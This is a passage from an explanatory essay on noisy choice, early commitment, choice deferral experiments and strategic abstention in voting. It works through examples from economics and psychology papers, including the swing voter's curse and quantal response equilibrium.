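In the coat example, a buyer with κ below 0.18 wants both coats available and prefers to choose early. Between 0.18 and 0.56, the buyer would rather have only the better coat available, but still prefers to choose early if both are. Above 0.56, the buyer still wants only the better coat available, but prefers to choose late if both are. No value of κ produces a buyer who wants both coats available and prefers to choose late, although Fudenberg and Strzalecki say many economists find this combination intuitive. They knew of no evidence on how common each combination is among real people.

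### Foreseeing one's own mistakes

In Ke's model, people know that they will make mistakes. A person first chooses a set and then chooses an option from it, with errors at both stages. The central assumption is that the person treats a set like a lottery that yields each option with the same probability. The person therefore treats reserving the two coats as a lottery with an 88% chance of a coat worth 10 and a 12% chance of a coat worth 8. The set is worth its softmax average, so the person may prefer a smaller set.

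A person who foresees a later mistake may still fail to prevent it, because the earlier choice is also noisy. The buyer in the example knows that reserving both coats is worth 9.76 and ordering the better one is worth 10, but with β = 1 still reserves both 44% of the time. The expected payoff of the whole procedure is 9.89.

Ke notes that such choices between sets can reveal what the noise is. If the noise were variation in the buyer's taste, the same buyer would reserve both coats 53% of the time. If the buyer chose uniformly at random by default and needed effort to choose better, the figure would be 36%. An economist would need many observations to detect such small differences, which also depend on the buyer correctly predicting how their later self will choose.

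People may well overestimate how accurately they will choose later. In the earlier example with a safe option S and a risky option T, a buyer who expects to make no errors will think that waiting to see T's value gains 1.00 over taking S. If the later choice has a noise level of β = 5, waiting loses 0.02. Ke assumes that people predict their own errors correctly on average, which rules out such overconfidence.

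Ke's model also allows people to make more errors as the stakes rise. In one illustration, a person picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 with 90% probability, but picks one worth 101 over one worth 100 with only 60% probability. The options differ by 1 in both cases, but the implied β rises from about 0.46 to 2.5. This person loses 0.1 on average by leaving the small decision open and 0.4 by leaving the large one open. Committing early is therefore more useful for the large decision if the person already knows which option is better.

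### Committing early when waiting is free

Economists who study decisions over time, such as when to replace a car or retire, often use models in which every action gets its own independent shock. Even actions with no immediate effect get one, such as signing up today for something that will arrive next year. The κ = 0 model with extreme value shocks is the standard example. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) compares these models with one in which shocks affect only the value of consumption. It finds that shocks to actions can produce a negative option value, meaning that people give up options they would lose nothing by keeping.

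In one example, a student has offers from two PhD programmes and will attend both visit days in any case. The student can choose before or after the visits, and will enrol on the same date either way. If shocks affect only the value of each programme, the student always waits, apart from ties, because waiting has no drawback and the student may learn something that changes the decision.

The student gains more by waiting when their taste is more likely to change. Suppose the two programmes are equally good on average, and the student's present taste will last with probability α. Otherwise, a new taste will replace it. Choosing now is worth α·β·ln 2 more than picking a programme at random, and choosing later is worth β·ln 2 more than picking at random. The gain from waiting is therefore (1 − α)·β·ln 2. At β = 1, this is 0.69 if the present taste is certain to be replaced (α = 0) and 0 if it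 is certain to last (α = 1).

With independent shocks to actions, the student decides to choose early more than half the time. A student who commits before the visits gets the larger of two shocks just for the act of signing, while one who waits gets the larger of two similar shocks a period later. Early choice is therefore worth more because its shock is discounted less. With equal programmes, β = 1 and δ = 0.9, it is worth 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62, compared with 0.81 × 0.69 = 0.56 for late choice.

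The student leans only slightly towards choosing early in this case. The decision about when to choose has its own shocks, so the student chooses early 51.6% of the time. With two programmes and extreme value shocks, this figure peaks at about 54% when δ is 0.5. The larger problem is that the student chooses early about half the time when they should never do so. Frick and colleagues also prove that if the programmes differ in value, noisier shocks make early choice more likely, even though they give the student more to learn by waiting.

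A simpler choice shows the same problem. Suppose a person can keep for later either one option worth 8 or both that option and another worth 10. With no discounting and independent extreme value shocks to actions, the chance that the person discards the better option rises from 11% at β = 1 to 21% at β = 2, even though the gain from keeping it rises from 2.13 to 2.63.

Frick and colleagues prove these results for any independent shocks with the same distribution, not just extreme value shocks, as long as shocks of every size are possible. The preference for early choice also holds if people have lasting differences in taste, or if the shocks to different actions in the same period are imperfectly correlated.

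Economists use shocks to actions for practical reasons. The shocks give every option some chance of being chosen, so no observation is impossible under the model, and the log-sum gives a simple formula for the value of future choices. Frick and colleagues argue against defending the resulting behaviour as human error, because people in these models value future sets by the expected maximum, shocks included, as if each shock were a real benefit. A person who regarded the shocks as errors would instead use the softmax average, as in Ke's model. Frick and colleagues add in a set of slides that negative option value may be acceptable in a model of consumers but is harder to defend in a model of profit-maximising firms.

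### How early commitment biases estimates

Few economists model how people decide when to choose, but many study stopping problems, in which a person can take something now or wait for more options. Frick and colleagues use the example of a buyer who can get an old iPhone today, or wait one period and then choose between the old model and a new one. An economist may want to estimate the buyer's discount factor δ from such choices.

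Suppose shocks really affect only the value of the phones. A buyer compares the old phone's value today, including its shock, with δ times the expected value of the better phone next period. The standard model adds another shock to waiting, so the comparison depends on the difference between two shocks and is noisier. Matching the same share of people who buy now then requires a larger gap between the average values of buying and waiting, and δ has to change to produce that gap.

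When more than half of buyers buy now, the standard model makes waiting look worse than it is and underestimates δ. It overestimates δ when fewer than half buy now. Frick and colleagues prove this for shocks with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. The corollary printed after their proof has the two directions reversed.

The figures below assume normal shocks with a standard deviation of 1 and average values, net of price, of 1 for the old phone and 0 for the new one. The expected value of the better phone next period is then 1.20.

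| True discount factor | Share who buy now | Estimate from the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 61% | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 52% | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 47% | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 44% | 1.00 |

The estimate is right only when the true discount factor is 0.83, where exactly half of buyers buy now. Otherwise, the estimate is √2 times as far from 0.83 as the true value is, because the difference between two independent normal shocks has √2 times the standard deviation of one. The estimate therefore makes a fairly patient buyer seem not to discount the future at all and an impatient buyer seem more impatient than they are.

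More data on the same decision would not reveal the mistake. Both models agree about choices next period, so they give the same estimate of the difference between the phones. Each can then match the share of early buyers by adjusting δ. Choices between a set and one of its subsets would be more informative, because a person with shocks only to consumption never picks the smaller set unless the two are tied.

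Frick and colleagues expect similar biases in studies of when people finish tasks or renew patents, but they leave open how large the bias is in real data. If every observed choice is possible without shocks to actions, they recommend leaving those shocks out, as Ariel Pakes did in a 1986 study of patent renewal. In other cases, they suggest a model with both kinds of shock, so that the weight on each can be estimated from the data.

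## Physicians and shoppers who put off choosing

The buyer who reserved two coats left the choice open to keep flexibility. People may also put off a choice because it is hard. Psychologists call this choice deferral, although someone who never returns to the choice has in effect abstained. In some well-known experiments, people became less likely to choose anything when a good option was added. Later studies have mostly failed to find this effect. But people do sometimes pay to put off a choice, and they gain only if waiting is worth more than they pay.

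### Experiments with a second good option

In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) argued that people are more likely to delay when they have reasons to choose different options. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) gives the figures for one example, involving music players. When the only player on offer was a Sony, 66% of people would buy it and 34% would wait. When a more expensive, more sophisticated Aiwa was also on offer, 27% would buy the Sony, 27% would buy the Aiwa and 46% would wait.

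A softmax chooser for whom waiting has a fixed value could not behave like this. Softmax would keep the odds between the Sony and waiting the same, so if 27% of people chose the Aiwa, 48% would buy the Sony and 25% would wait. In any model where the value of waiting does not depend on the menu, adding an option can reduce the share of people who wait but cannot increase it. However, waiting might reasonably become more attractive if a second bargain suggests that more will follow.

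Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, reported a similar effect among 287 family physicians in Ontario. The physicians read about a patient with osteoarthritis and decided whether to prescribe a new drug. Of those who could prescribe only one drug, 72% did so, but only 53% of those who could choose between two prescribed either. In the same study, 41 members of the provincial parliament considered closing a hospital, and those considering two hospitals were more likely to close none. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* quotes the researchers' caution that such effects are "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions".

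Other researchers have since repeated the arthritis scenario. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, surveyed 190 physicians and found no difference between one drug and two. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite of the original effect in a randomised trial with 402 physicians in the United States. In an updated version of the scenario, 57.5% chose to add a drug when only one was available, and 67.8% did when there were two to choose from. In a second scenario, a patient with back pain asked for more of an opioid, and an alert suggested other painkillers. When the alert listed one alternative, 30.5% of physicians switched, compared with 56.4% when it listed two or more. A third or fourth alternative made no difference.

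Altinger and colleagues suggest that a longer list of similar drugs may have worked as an implicit recommendation. The physicians came from a paid online panel, so they may not behave the same way with real patients, but the 1995 study also used written scenarios. (The trial report gives the 1995 results as 47% and 28%. Those are the shares of physicians who did not prescribe, in reverse order.)

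*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) reports the largest test of whether conflict leads people to defer choices, with 40 direct and conceptual replications and 26,703 participants. The replications covered choices with one option or two, choices in which one option was clearly better, and choices with easy or difficult trade-offs. Evangelidis and colleagues conclude that researchers have yet to show a robust link between conflict and deferral, which casts doubt on this whole line of research.

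Research on choice overload, in which long menus make people less likely to choose, has had a similar history. In 2000, Iyengar and Lepper reported that shoppers bought jam less often from a display of 24 kinds than from one of 6. When Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect was close to zero, but effects varied widely between experiments. In 2015, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman used a meta-analysis to find out when overload occurs. They noted that shoppers are more likely to buy from a range that contains a clearly best option.

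People may hesitate for reasons unrelated to the number of options. Dhar (1997) found that people deferred more when two options were close in attractiveness, and that this effect shrank if they first practised trading off the options' features against money. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* describes seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, unless one option was clearly best. They did so even when delay cost money and had no material benefit. If people make more errors when the stakes are high, as Ke suggests, they may have reason to be wary of important decisions, but delay helps only if they will choose better later.

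### Forced and free choices between headsets

*Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments at the University of St Andrews that tested whether people choose more consistently when they are free not to choose. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets, drawn from five with similar prices but different features. One group of 128 had to pick a headset from every menu, while another group of 154 could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

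At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each participant, who then made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they chose. In the first experiment, winners paid £1 if they had deferred at that menu and £4 if they had earlier picked a different headset. Deferring was therefore cheaper for anyone who thought they had more than a one in four chance of switching. In the second experiment, the charges were £0.50 and £6, which lowered the threshold to one in twelve. Participants in the first experiment could try on the headsets before the final choice, which gave them a reason to wait. Those in the second received no new information, yet they deferred about as often.

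About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred at about 12 menus on average. The researchers then checked for choice cycles, such as picking A over B in one menu and B over A in another. They also counted the fewest choices each person would have had to change to be fully consistent.

| Measure | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| People with no choice cycles | 57% | 71% |
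| Choices to change, on average | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| No cycles, among the most indecisive third | 46% | 76% |
| No cycles, among the most decisive third | 69% | 71% |

The third and fourth rows use participants' answers to a personality questionnaire. Being able to defer made a clear difference only for people who described themselves as indecisive. This suggests that they deferred on the menus where they would otherwise have chosen erratically.

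Part of the difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have been consistent on the same menus. The scores were then 57.0% for forced choice and 62.6% for free choice, a gap of about 6 points instead of 14. In the first experiment, they also excluded 58 people for deferring when only one headset was on offer. Only people in the free-choice group could do this, so the exclusion may have made the two groups less comparable. The second experiment had no one-headset menus and also showed a gap of 14 points before the correction, but it had too few participants for the gap to be statistically significant.

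### Three reasons for deferring

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one. In *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, Gerasimou (2016) uses this story to introduce one of three reasons for not choosing, and gives a decision rule for each.

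- **The options cannot be compared.** The person takes an option only if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu. Schelling could not say that either encyclopedia was at least as good as the other, so he bought neither.
- **The options are all unattractive.** The person has a fixed standard and takes the best option only if it is better than that standard.
- **There are too many options.** The person has a limit on how complex a menu may be, such as a maximum number of options. Within the limit, they take the best option. Beyond it, they defer.

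None of these people makes errors. Whenever they choose, they take an option at least as good as everything else on offer. The rules differ in what happens as the menu grows.

| Reason for deferring | Always takes an option offered alone | A good extra option can cause deferral | A clearly best extra option can end deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot compare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unattractive | No | No | Yes |
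| Too many | Yes | Yes | No |

The original results for music players and arthritis drugs fit the first and third rules but not the second. Overload disappears when one option is clearly best. This favours incomparability over a limit on complexity, because a person with such a limit would defer without noticing the best option.

The value of deferring also depends on the reason for it. If every option is unattractive, abstaining is the best fixed option. If there are too many options, deferring saves effort. Someone who cannot compare the options may gain nothing by waiting unless they can make up their mind later. Gerasimou treats not choosing in this case as worse than any of the options, much as a patient may be worse off with no drug than with either of two drugs.

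In the headset experiments, the incomparability rule fitted better than ordinary utility maximisation for more than 80% of the people who deferred. This is weaker support than it seems, because the comparison used a version of utility maximisation in which people can never defer.

### Choosing only when two evaluations agree

People who hesitate probably also make errors. Gerasimou (2026), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, combines hesitation with softmax choice in a model called the quadratic logit. Suppose a person compares insurance plans in the morning and again in the evening. Each comparison is noisy, and the person buys a plan only if it comes out best both times. If a single comparison puts option i first with the softmax probability πᵢ, and the two comparisons are independent, then

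probability of choosing i = πᵢ²,

probability of deferring = 1 − Σ πᵢ².

With options worth 10 and 8 and a noise level of β = 1, one comparison favours the better option 88% of the time. Two comparisons both favour it 77.6% of the time and both favour the worse option 1.4% of the time. They disagree in the remaining 21% of cases, so the person defers. When the person does choose, they are right 98% of the time. Squaring the probabilities doubles the exponent in the softmax formula, so a person who doesn't defer chooses like a softmax chooser with half the noise.

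People defer most when the options are similarly good. With n equally good options, the person defers with probability 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two options and 90% for ten. Adding an option can raise or lower deferral. If a menu has two options worth 10 and 8, adding a third worth 10 raises the deferral rate from 21% to 56%, but adding a fourth worth 13 then lowers it to 18%. Gerasimou presents this rise and fall as an explanation for the mixed evidence on choice overload.

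The model also assumes that a person always takes an option offered alone, but 34% of shoppers would not buy the Sony when it was the only player, and 28% of the Ontario physicians did not prescribe the only drug. Gerasimou makes this assumption to isolate the effect of difficulty, so a realistic model would also need to let people reject options they find unattractive.

### When hesitation pays

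Gerasimou measures a consumer's welfare by adding up the value of each option times the probability of choosing it, so deferring counts for nothing. The calculation that follows is not his. It gives deferring a fixed value v, which covers whatever happens next. For the options worth 10 and 8, the expected payoff of the two-comparison rule is

0.776 × 10 + 0.014 × 8 + 0.210 × v = 7.87 + 0.21v.

A person who has to choose after one comparison averages 9.76. Being free to defer improves on this if v is greater than 9, which is halfway between the two options' values. The rules lead to different results only when the two comparisons disagree. In that case the first comparison is as likely to be wrong as right, so following it is worth 9 on average.

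Taking the better option is worth 10, and the two-comparison rule beats that only if v, the value of deferring, is greater than about 10.14. It has to be slightly more than 10 to make up for the cases in which both comparisons are wrong. But if v is above 10, deferring every time is better than using the rule. So anyone who knows the values should never use the rule, in line with the bound on random choice.

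The rule makes more sense for someone who knows that one option is worth 10 and the other 8, but not which is which. Choosing then yields 9.96 on average if the two comparisons agree and 9 if they disagree. Deferring only after a disagreement is therefore the best use of two comparisons whenever v is between 9 and 9.96. This is Chow's reject option again, with agreement between the comparisons as the measure of confidence.

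The same calculation for other pairs of options, again at β = 1, gives these results.

| Options | Deferral rate | Right when choosing | v needed to beat one noisy choice | v needed to beat taking the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50% | – | 10 | 10 |
| 10 and 9 | 39% | 88% | 9.5 | 10.18 |
| 10 and 8 | 21% | 98% | 9 | 10.14 |
| 10 and 6 | 4% | over 99.9% | 8 | 10.04 |

The person hesitates most when the options are close in value, even though an error matters least then. When both options are worth 10, flipping a coin would work as well as any amount of thought, but the person still defers half the time. So how hard a choice feels doesn't reliably show whether delay is worthwhile.

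The value of v depends on what happens after the person defers. If the two arthritis drugs are worth 10 and 8 to a patient and deferring means going without, so that v is 5, a physician who follows the two-comparison rule achieves 8.92 on average, compared with 9.76 for one who decides after a single comparison. If the person instead makes one more noisy comparison later and acts on it, v is 9.76 minus the loss from the delay, and deferring is worthwhile if that loss is below 0.76. With no loss, the whole procedure averages 9.92, the same as following the majority of three comparisons.

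These figures depend on errors being independent, which Gerasimou admits is a demanding assumption. Someone who misreads an insurance policy in the morning may misread it the same way in the evening. Suppose that half the time the second comparison just repeats the first. The person then defers half as often and is right only 93% of the time when they choose. The threshold of 9 stays the same, but v would have to exceed 11.27 to beat taking the better option.

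Buyers' hesitation can also change what firms offer. Gerasimou considers two competing firms, where a product's value is its quality divided by its price. If buyers choose by the ordinary logit rule, this value settles at one third. (The paper's text gives a half, but its formula gives a third.) If buyers follow the quadratic rule, it rises to a half, because each firm works harder to stand out. The two products are then equally good, so half of the buyers buy nothing. Buyers gain on average only if buying nothing is worth more than a sixth on the same scale. The bound for known values does not apply here, just as it does not apply against an opponent who adapts.

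### How well the rule fits real choices

Gerasimou tested the model on data from Bhatia and Mullett, who asked 58 people to rate 100 popular films and then, for each of 100 pairs, to choose a film or defer. He compared four models on each pair: the quadratic logit, a more general version that replaces the square with a fitted exponent, and two ordinary logit models that treat deferring as one more option, with a fixed value in one and a random value in the other.

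The ordinary logit with a fixed value for deferring fitted best on 75 of the 100 pairs by one standard criterion and on 60 by another that penalises extra parameters more heavily. The quadratic logit fitted best on only 2 pairs by the first criterion and 12 by the second. The general version predicted the most individual decisions correctly, 41.6% compared with 35.6% for the ordinary logit with a fixed value. But when each model was tested on a pair left out of its data, the ordinary logit predicted choices better on 68 pairs and the general version on 17.

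The fitted exponent averaged about 1.5, where 1 describes a person who never hesitates and 2 gives the quadratic rule. It tended to be higher for pairs of films with similar ratings, as expected if people deferred because the films were hard to compare, but the correlation was weak (−0.17). For most pairs, an ordinary logit in which people defer because neither film appeals to them explained the choices at least as well.

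## Voters who abstain and leave the decision to the better informed

Unlike a shopper who leaves without buying, a voter who abstains leaves the choice to the other voters, because the election will have a winner either way. In 1994, about 3.1 million people in Illinois voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution. The effort of getting to a polling station cannot explain the gap, because these people were already there, and ballot fatigue cannot explain it either, because amendments came first on the ballot. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) argue instead, in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, that a voter who knows little can do better by abstaining, even if voting takes no effort and the voter thinks one side is probably better.

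### One random vote against an informed one

Suppose two voters both want the group to pick the right one of two options. One knows which it is and the other has no idea. If the uninformed voter abstains, the group is right 100% of the time. If the uninformed voter picks a side at random, the two agree half the time and the group is right. The other half of the time they tie, and a coin toss gives the right answer in half of those cases. The group's success rate falls to

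½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

If the informed voter is right only with probability r, one random vote lowers the group's success rate from r to (r + ½)/2. More random votes lower it further. When one voter knows the answer, ten random votes reduce the success rate to 62%, and a hundred reduce it to 54%. In the covariance identity, a random vote adds no covariance with the options' values and dilutes the covariance from the informed vote.

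A voter who has an opinion may still do better to abstain. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's main example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost may be high or low. Everyone prefers the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. The uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that the cost is high. If one of them votes for the status quo against a single informed voter, the group is right 95% of the time, because the two votes tie when the cost is low and the tie is broken at random. If the uninformed voter abstains, the informed voter decides and the group is always right.

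### Only a decisive vote matters

Now add a second uninformed voter, who votes for the status quo. The first uninformed voter has three possible moves.

| First uninformed voter | Cost is high (90%) | Cost is low (10%) | Group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the status quo | Right | Wrong | 90% |
| Abstains | Right | Tie | 95% |
| Votes for the alternative | Right | Right | 100% |

When the cost is high, the status quo already has two votes and the first voter cannot change the result. The first voter can change it only when the cost is low, so even a person who is 90% sure that the status quo is better should vote against it. But if both uninformed voters did this, the alternative would always win and the group would be right only 10% of the time. If both abstain, the group is always right, so neither can improve the result by voting.

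The same reasoning gives a general test. A vote for option x changes the result in two situations. If the other votes are tied, it turns a coin toss into a win for x, and if x is one vote behind, it turns a loss into a coin toss. Either way, x's chance of winning rises by a half. If the right result is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the gain from voting for x instead of abstaining is

½ × [Pr(decisive and x is right) − Pr(decisive and x is wrong)].

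A person should vote for an option only if it is more likely to be right than wrong in the situations where their vote for it would decide the outcome. Both options can fail this test at once, because a vote for one is decisive in different situations from a vote for the other. Informed voters support the right option, so an option that is one vote behind is more likely to be wrong.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer compare this with the winner's curse in auctions. A company that bids its own estimate of an oil lease's value wins when its estimate is the highest, and the highest estimate is probably too high. A careful bidder allows for this and bids less. Similarly, a careful voter asks what must be true if one vote could settle the election.

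Their formal result is that an uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for the two candidates strictly prefers to abstain. This result requires some chance that other voters are informed and some uncertainty about how many people will vote. Fey and Kim (2000), in *The Swing Voter's Curse: Comment*, found that the published proof relied on an incorrect equation, and gave a correct proof.

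### Voting to cancel out partisans

The second uninformed voter in the table behaves like a partisan, who supports one side whatever the facts. The first voter's best move is to cancel that vote, which leaves the decision to the informed voter. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that uninformed voters do much the same in a large election.

In their model, a share p₀ of the population are partisans of candidate 0, a share p₁ are partisans of candidate 1, and a share pᵢ are independents who want whichever candidate is right. A fraction q of the independents know which one that is. If the uninformed independents outnumber the lead that one side has in partisans, just enough of them vote for the other side to cancel that lead, and the rest abstain. The share of the population that abstains is then about

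pᵢ(1 − q) − |p₀ − p₁|.

They illustrate this with 36% partisans of candidate 0, 28% partisans of candidate 1, and 36% independents, a tenth of whom are informed. The uninformed independents make up 32.4% of the population, of which 8 percentage points vote for candidate 1 and 24.4 abstain. Each candidate then has votes from 36% of the population, so the informed 3.6% decide the election. If the uninformed independents had all voted for the candidate they thought more likely to be right, that candidate would have won regardless of the facts.

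If the uninformed independents are too few to cancel one side's lead in partisans, they all vote for the other side. As long as the independents as a whole outnumber that lead, the right candidate still wins almost every time in a large enough election. If the lead is larger than the total number of independents, the side with more partisans wins.

More information raises turnout in this model, even though it makes each vote less likely to be decisive. If a fifth of the independents in the example were informed instead of a tenth, abstention would fall from 24% to 21%, while the winner's margin would rise from about 5% to 9% of the votes cast. In theories where people weigh the burden of voting against the chance of being decisive, a wider expected margin should lower turnout.

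Feddersen and Pesendorfer note that better-educated people vote more, and cite an estimate that four more years of schooling raise the likelihood of voting by 4 to 13 percentage points. This is weak support for their theory, since education may also make people more interested in politics or give them a stronger sense of duty. Their model also doesn't explain well why people go to the polls at all. If voting took even a little time or effort, nobody in a large electorate would vote in the model, because one vote is so unlikely to decide the result. The theory is therefore better at explaining why people who are already at the polls leave some questions blank. It also assumes that uninformed voters believe informed independents share their aims. An uninformed voter who doubts this has less reason to leave the decision to them.

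### When the less accurate should stay out

Most voters know something, so a more realistic comparison is between people of different accuracy. Take a committee of three whose members are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and suppose their errors are independent. Majority rule is right if the best member is right and at least one other agrees, or if the best member is wrong and both others are right:

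0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 79.2%.

The best member alone would be right 90% of the time, so the other two should stay out.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how a group with a common goal but unequal abilities should combine its members' judgements. Suppose the two options are equally likely to be right beforehand, the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and members err independently. If option A is right, the probability of a particular split is the product of pᵢ over the members who chose A and of 1 − pᵢ over those who chose B. If B is right, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ change places. Dividing one product by the other shows that the group should choose A when

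Π pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over A's supporters > Π pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over B's supporters.

Berend and Sapir state the rule in this form in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. Taking logarithms turns it into a weighted vote, in which each member's weight is the log-odds ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). A member who is right half the time has a weight of 0, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, since the group should do the opposite of what that member recommends.

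Under the rule, two members who are each right 60% of the time have odds of 1.5 each, or 2.25 together. A third member with accuracy p should overrule them if p/(1 − p) is greater than 2.25, so the break-even accuracy is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. The member with an accuracy of 0.9 has odds of 9. Two equally accurate members should overrule that member only if each has odds above 3, which requires an accuracy above 0.75.

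Abstention is a crude substitute for these weights, because each member's vote can only count fully or not at all. Suppose six people with an accuracy of 0.6 join the member whose accuracy is 0.9. Weighted voting would let the six overrule the best member only if they all agreed, and the group would be right 90.1% of the time. If the six abstained, the best member alone would be right 90% of the time.

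The break-even accuracy also depends on members making errors independently. If the two less accurate members always vote the same way because they read the same newspaper, they always outvote the best member. The group is then right only as often as they are, so they should abstain.

Having only one of the two less accurate members abstain may not help, even when both should. The following figures are for a committee whose best member has an accuracy of 0.9 and always votes.

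| Accuracy of the other two | All three vote | One abstains | Both abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 79.2% | 75.0% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 86.8% | 80.0% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 90.0% | 82.5% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 92.8% | 85.0% | 90% |

A less accurate member, with an accuracy of 0.6, should vote if both colleagues vote. The best member and the other colleague disagree 42% of the time, and the third vote breaks the tie correctly in 60% of those cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But if the other colleague abstains, the member's vote matters only when it contradicts the best member, who is right in 86% of such cases, so the member should abstain too. There are therefore two equilibria, in which no member can improve the result by changing only their own choice: all three members vote, or both less accurate members abstain. Both are also equilibria at an accuracy of 0.8, but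 the result is then better when all three vote, because the less accurate members correct enough of the best member's errors.

McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, extends the swing voter's curse to electorates in which expertise varies continuously, so that everybody has at least a slight reason to favour one side. Many people still abstain, because a single vote is more likely to be decisive when it is mistaken than when it is correct. This happens because other voters are more likely to choose the better policy than the worse one.

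### Abstention in the laboratory

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, ran the first experimental test of the theory. They varied the number of voters, how much the voters knew, the share of partisans and the prior probability that each option was right. Subjects adjusted their votes to offset the partisans, as the theory predicts, though not completely. Voters who simply supported the likelier option would have responded to the prior and ignored the partisans.

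In the working-paper version, Battaglini and colleagues add that the results clearly contradict the idea that voters consider only which option looks better. Turnout, margins of victory and the quality of the groups' decisions were all close to the theory's predictions, even though individuals behaved differently and not all of them followed the theory.

The committee with two equilibria is a harder test because voters also have to guess what the others will do. Morton and Tyran (2011), in *Let the experts decide*, studied committees whose members had information of different quality. When the difference was large enough that the less informed should have abstained, most groups settled on having them abstain. When the difference was small and everyone should have voted, the less informed still abstained about half the time.

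Abstaining half the time can be worse than either always voting or always abstaining. Suppose the two less accurate members in the last row of the table, with accuracies of 0.8, each abstain half the time, independently of each other. They both vote in a quarter of cases, both abstain in a quarter, and split in the remaining half. The group is then right

¼ × 92.8 + ½ × 85 + ¼ × 90 = 88.2%

of the time. This is less than the 90% it would achieve if both always stayed out.

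Other subjects have abstained too little. *The curse of uninformed voting* (Großer and Seebauer, 2016) reports an experiment in which members of small groups (three or seven people, according to an earlier version of the paper) had the same interests and could each buy an imperfect signal about which option was better. Everyone had to vote under one rule and could abstain under the other. People who had bought no signal often voted even when they could abstain, and groups performed poorly under both rules.

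Großer and Seebauer also found that people bought signals more often when they had to vote. Allowing abstention can therefore make a group less informed, because people who can leave a decision to others have less reason to learn about it. The 90% in the table is based on a fixed accuracy for the best member, but if each member hopes that another will do the research, the group may have no well-informed member to defer to.

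These experiments suggest opposite conclusions, but their subjects also knew different things. Morton and Tyran's less informed members knew that someone else had better information, whereas Großer and Seebauer's subjects could not be sure that anyone else in their group had bought a signal. If nobody had, an uninformed vote did no harm, since the result would have been a guess anyway. This uncertainty may have made the harm from voting blindly less obvious, although it gave subjects no reason to vote.

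### Voters who make errors and expect others to

The theory so far assumes that voters choose their best move without error and expect the others to do the same. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, drop both assumptions. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player chooses noisily and allows for the other players' errors when judging each move. Each player expects the others to choose with the probabilities they actually use. With softmax errors, the value of each move in the softmax formula is its expected payoff given those probabilities.

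Suppose a group has one informed voter, who knows the right option, and two uninformed voters, who think the two options are equally likely to be right. A right decision is worth 1 to everyone and a wrong one 0. Each voter chooses by softmax among voting for one option, voting for the other, and abstaining. Let v be the probability that an uninformed voter votes, and let r and w be the probabilities that the informed voter votes for the right and the wrong option.

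If the other uninformed voter votes, abstaining makes no difference to the group's chance of being right. If the other abstains, abstaining too raises that chance from 75% to 100% when the informed voter votes correctly, and lowers it from 25% to 0 when the informed voter errs. The incentive to abstain instead of voting is therefore

¼ × (1 − v) × (r − w).

Noise weakens this incentive by making the informed voter less reliable, which lowers r − w, and by making the other uninformed voter more likely to vote, which raises v. The weaker incentive then leads to still more voting. The table gives the equilibrium for several noise levels. One column shows how often an uninformed voter would vote at the same β if they expected the others to make no errors.

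| Noise level β | Incentive to abstain | Uninformed voter votes | Votes if expecting no errors | Group is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.246 | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.188 | 23% | 14% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 57% | 36% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| very large | 0 | 67% | 67% | 50% |

At β = 0.1, uninformed voters vote 23% of the time if they expect others to make errors, compared with 14% if they do not. So part of their apparent carelessness is a reasonable response to the carelessness of others. The abstention rate alone cannot separate this response from the voters' own carelessness, because a voter who chooses more noisily but expects fewer errors from others could abstain equally often.

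McKelvey and Palfrey prove that as softmax noise goes to zero, QRE approaches Nash equilibria, which are error-free, and in nearly every game it selects one of them. In the example, both uninformed voters abstain in one Nash equilibrium and vote at random in another. Voting at random is an equilibrium without noise because neither voter can raise the group's 75% success rate by abstaining alone. But with even slight noise, each might occasionally abstain, which gives the other a reason to abstain too. As β falls to 0, QRE approaches the equilibrium in which both abstain.

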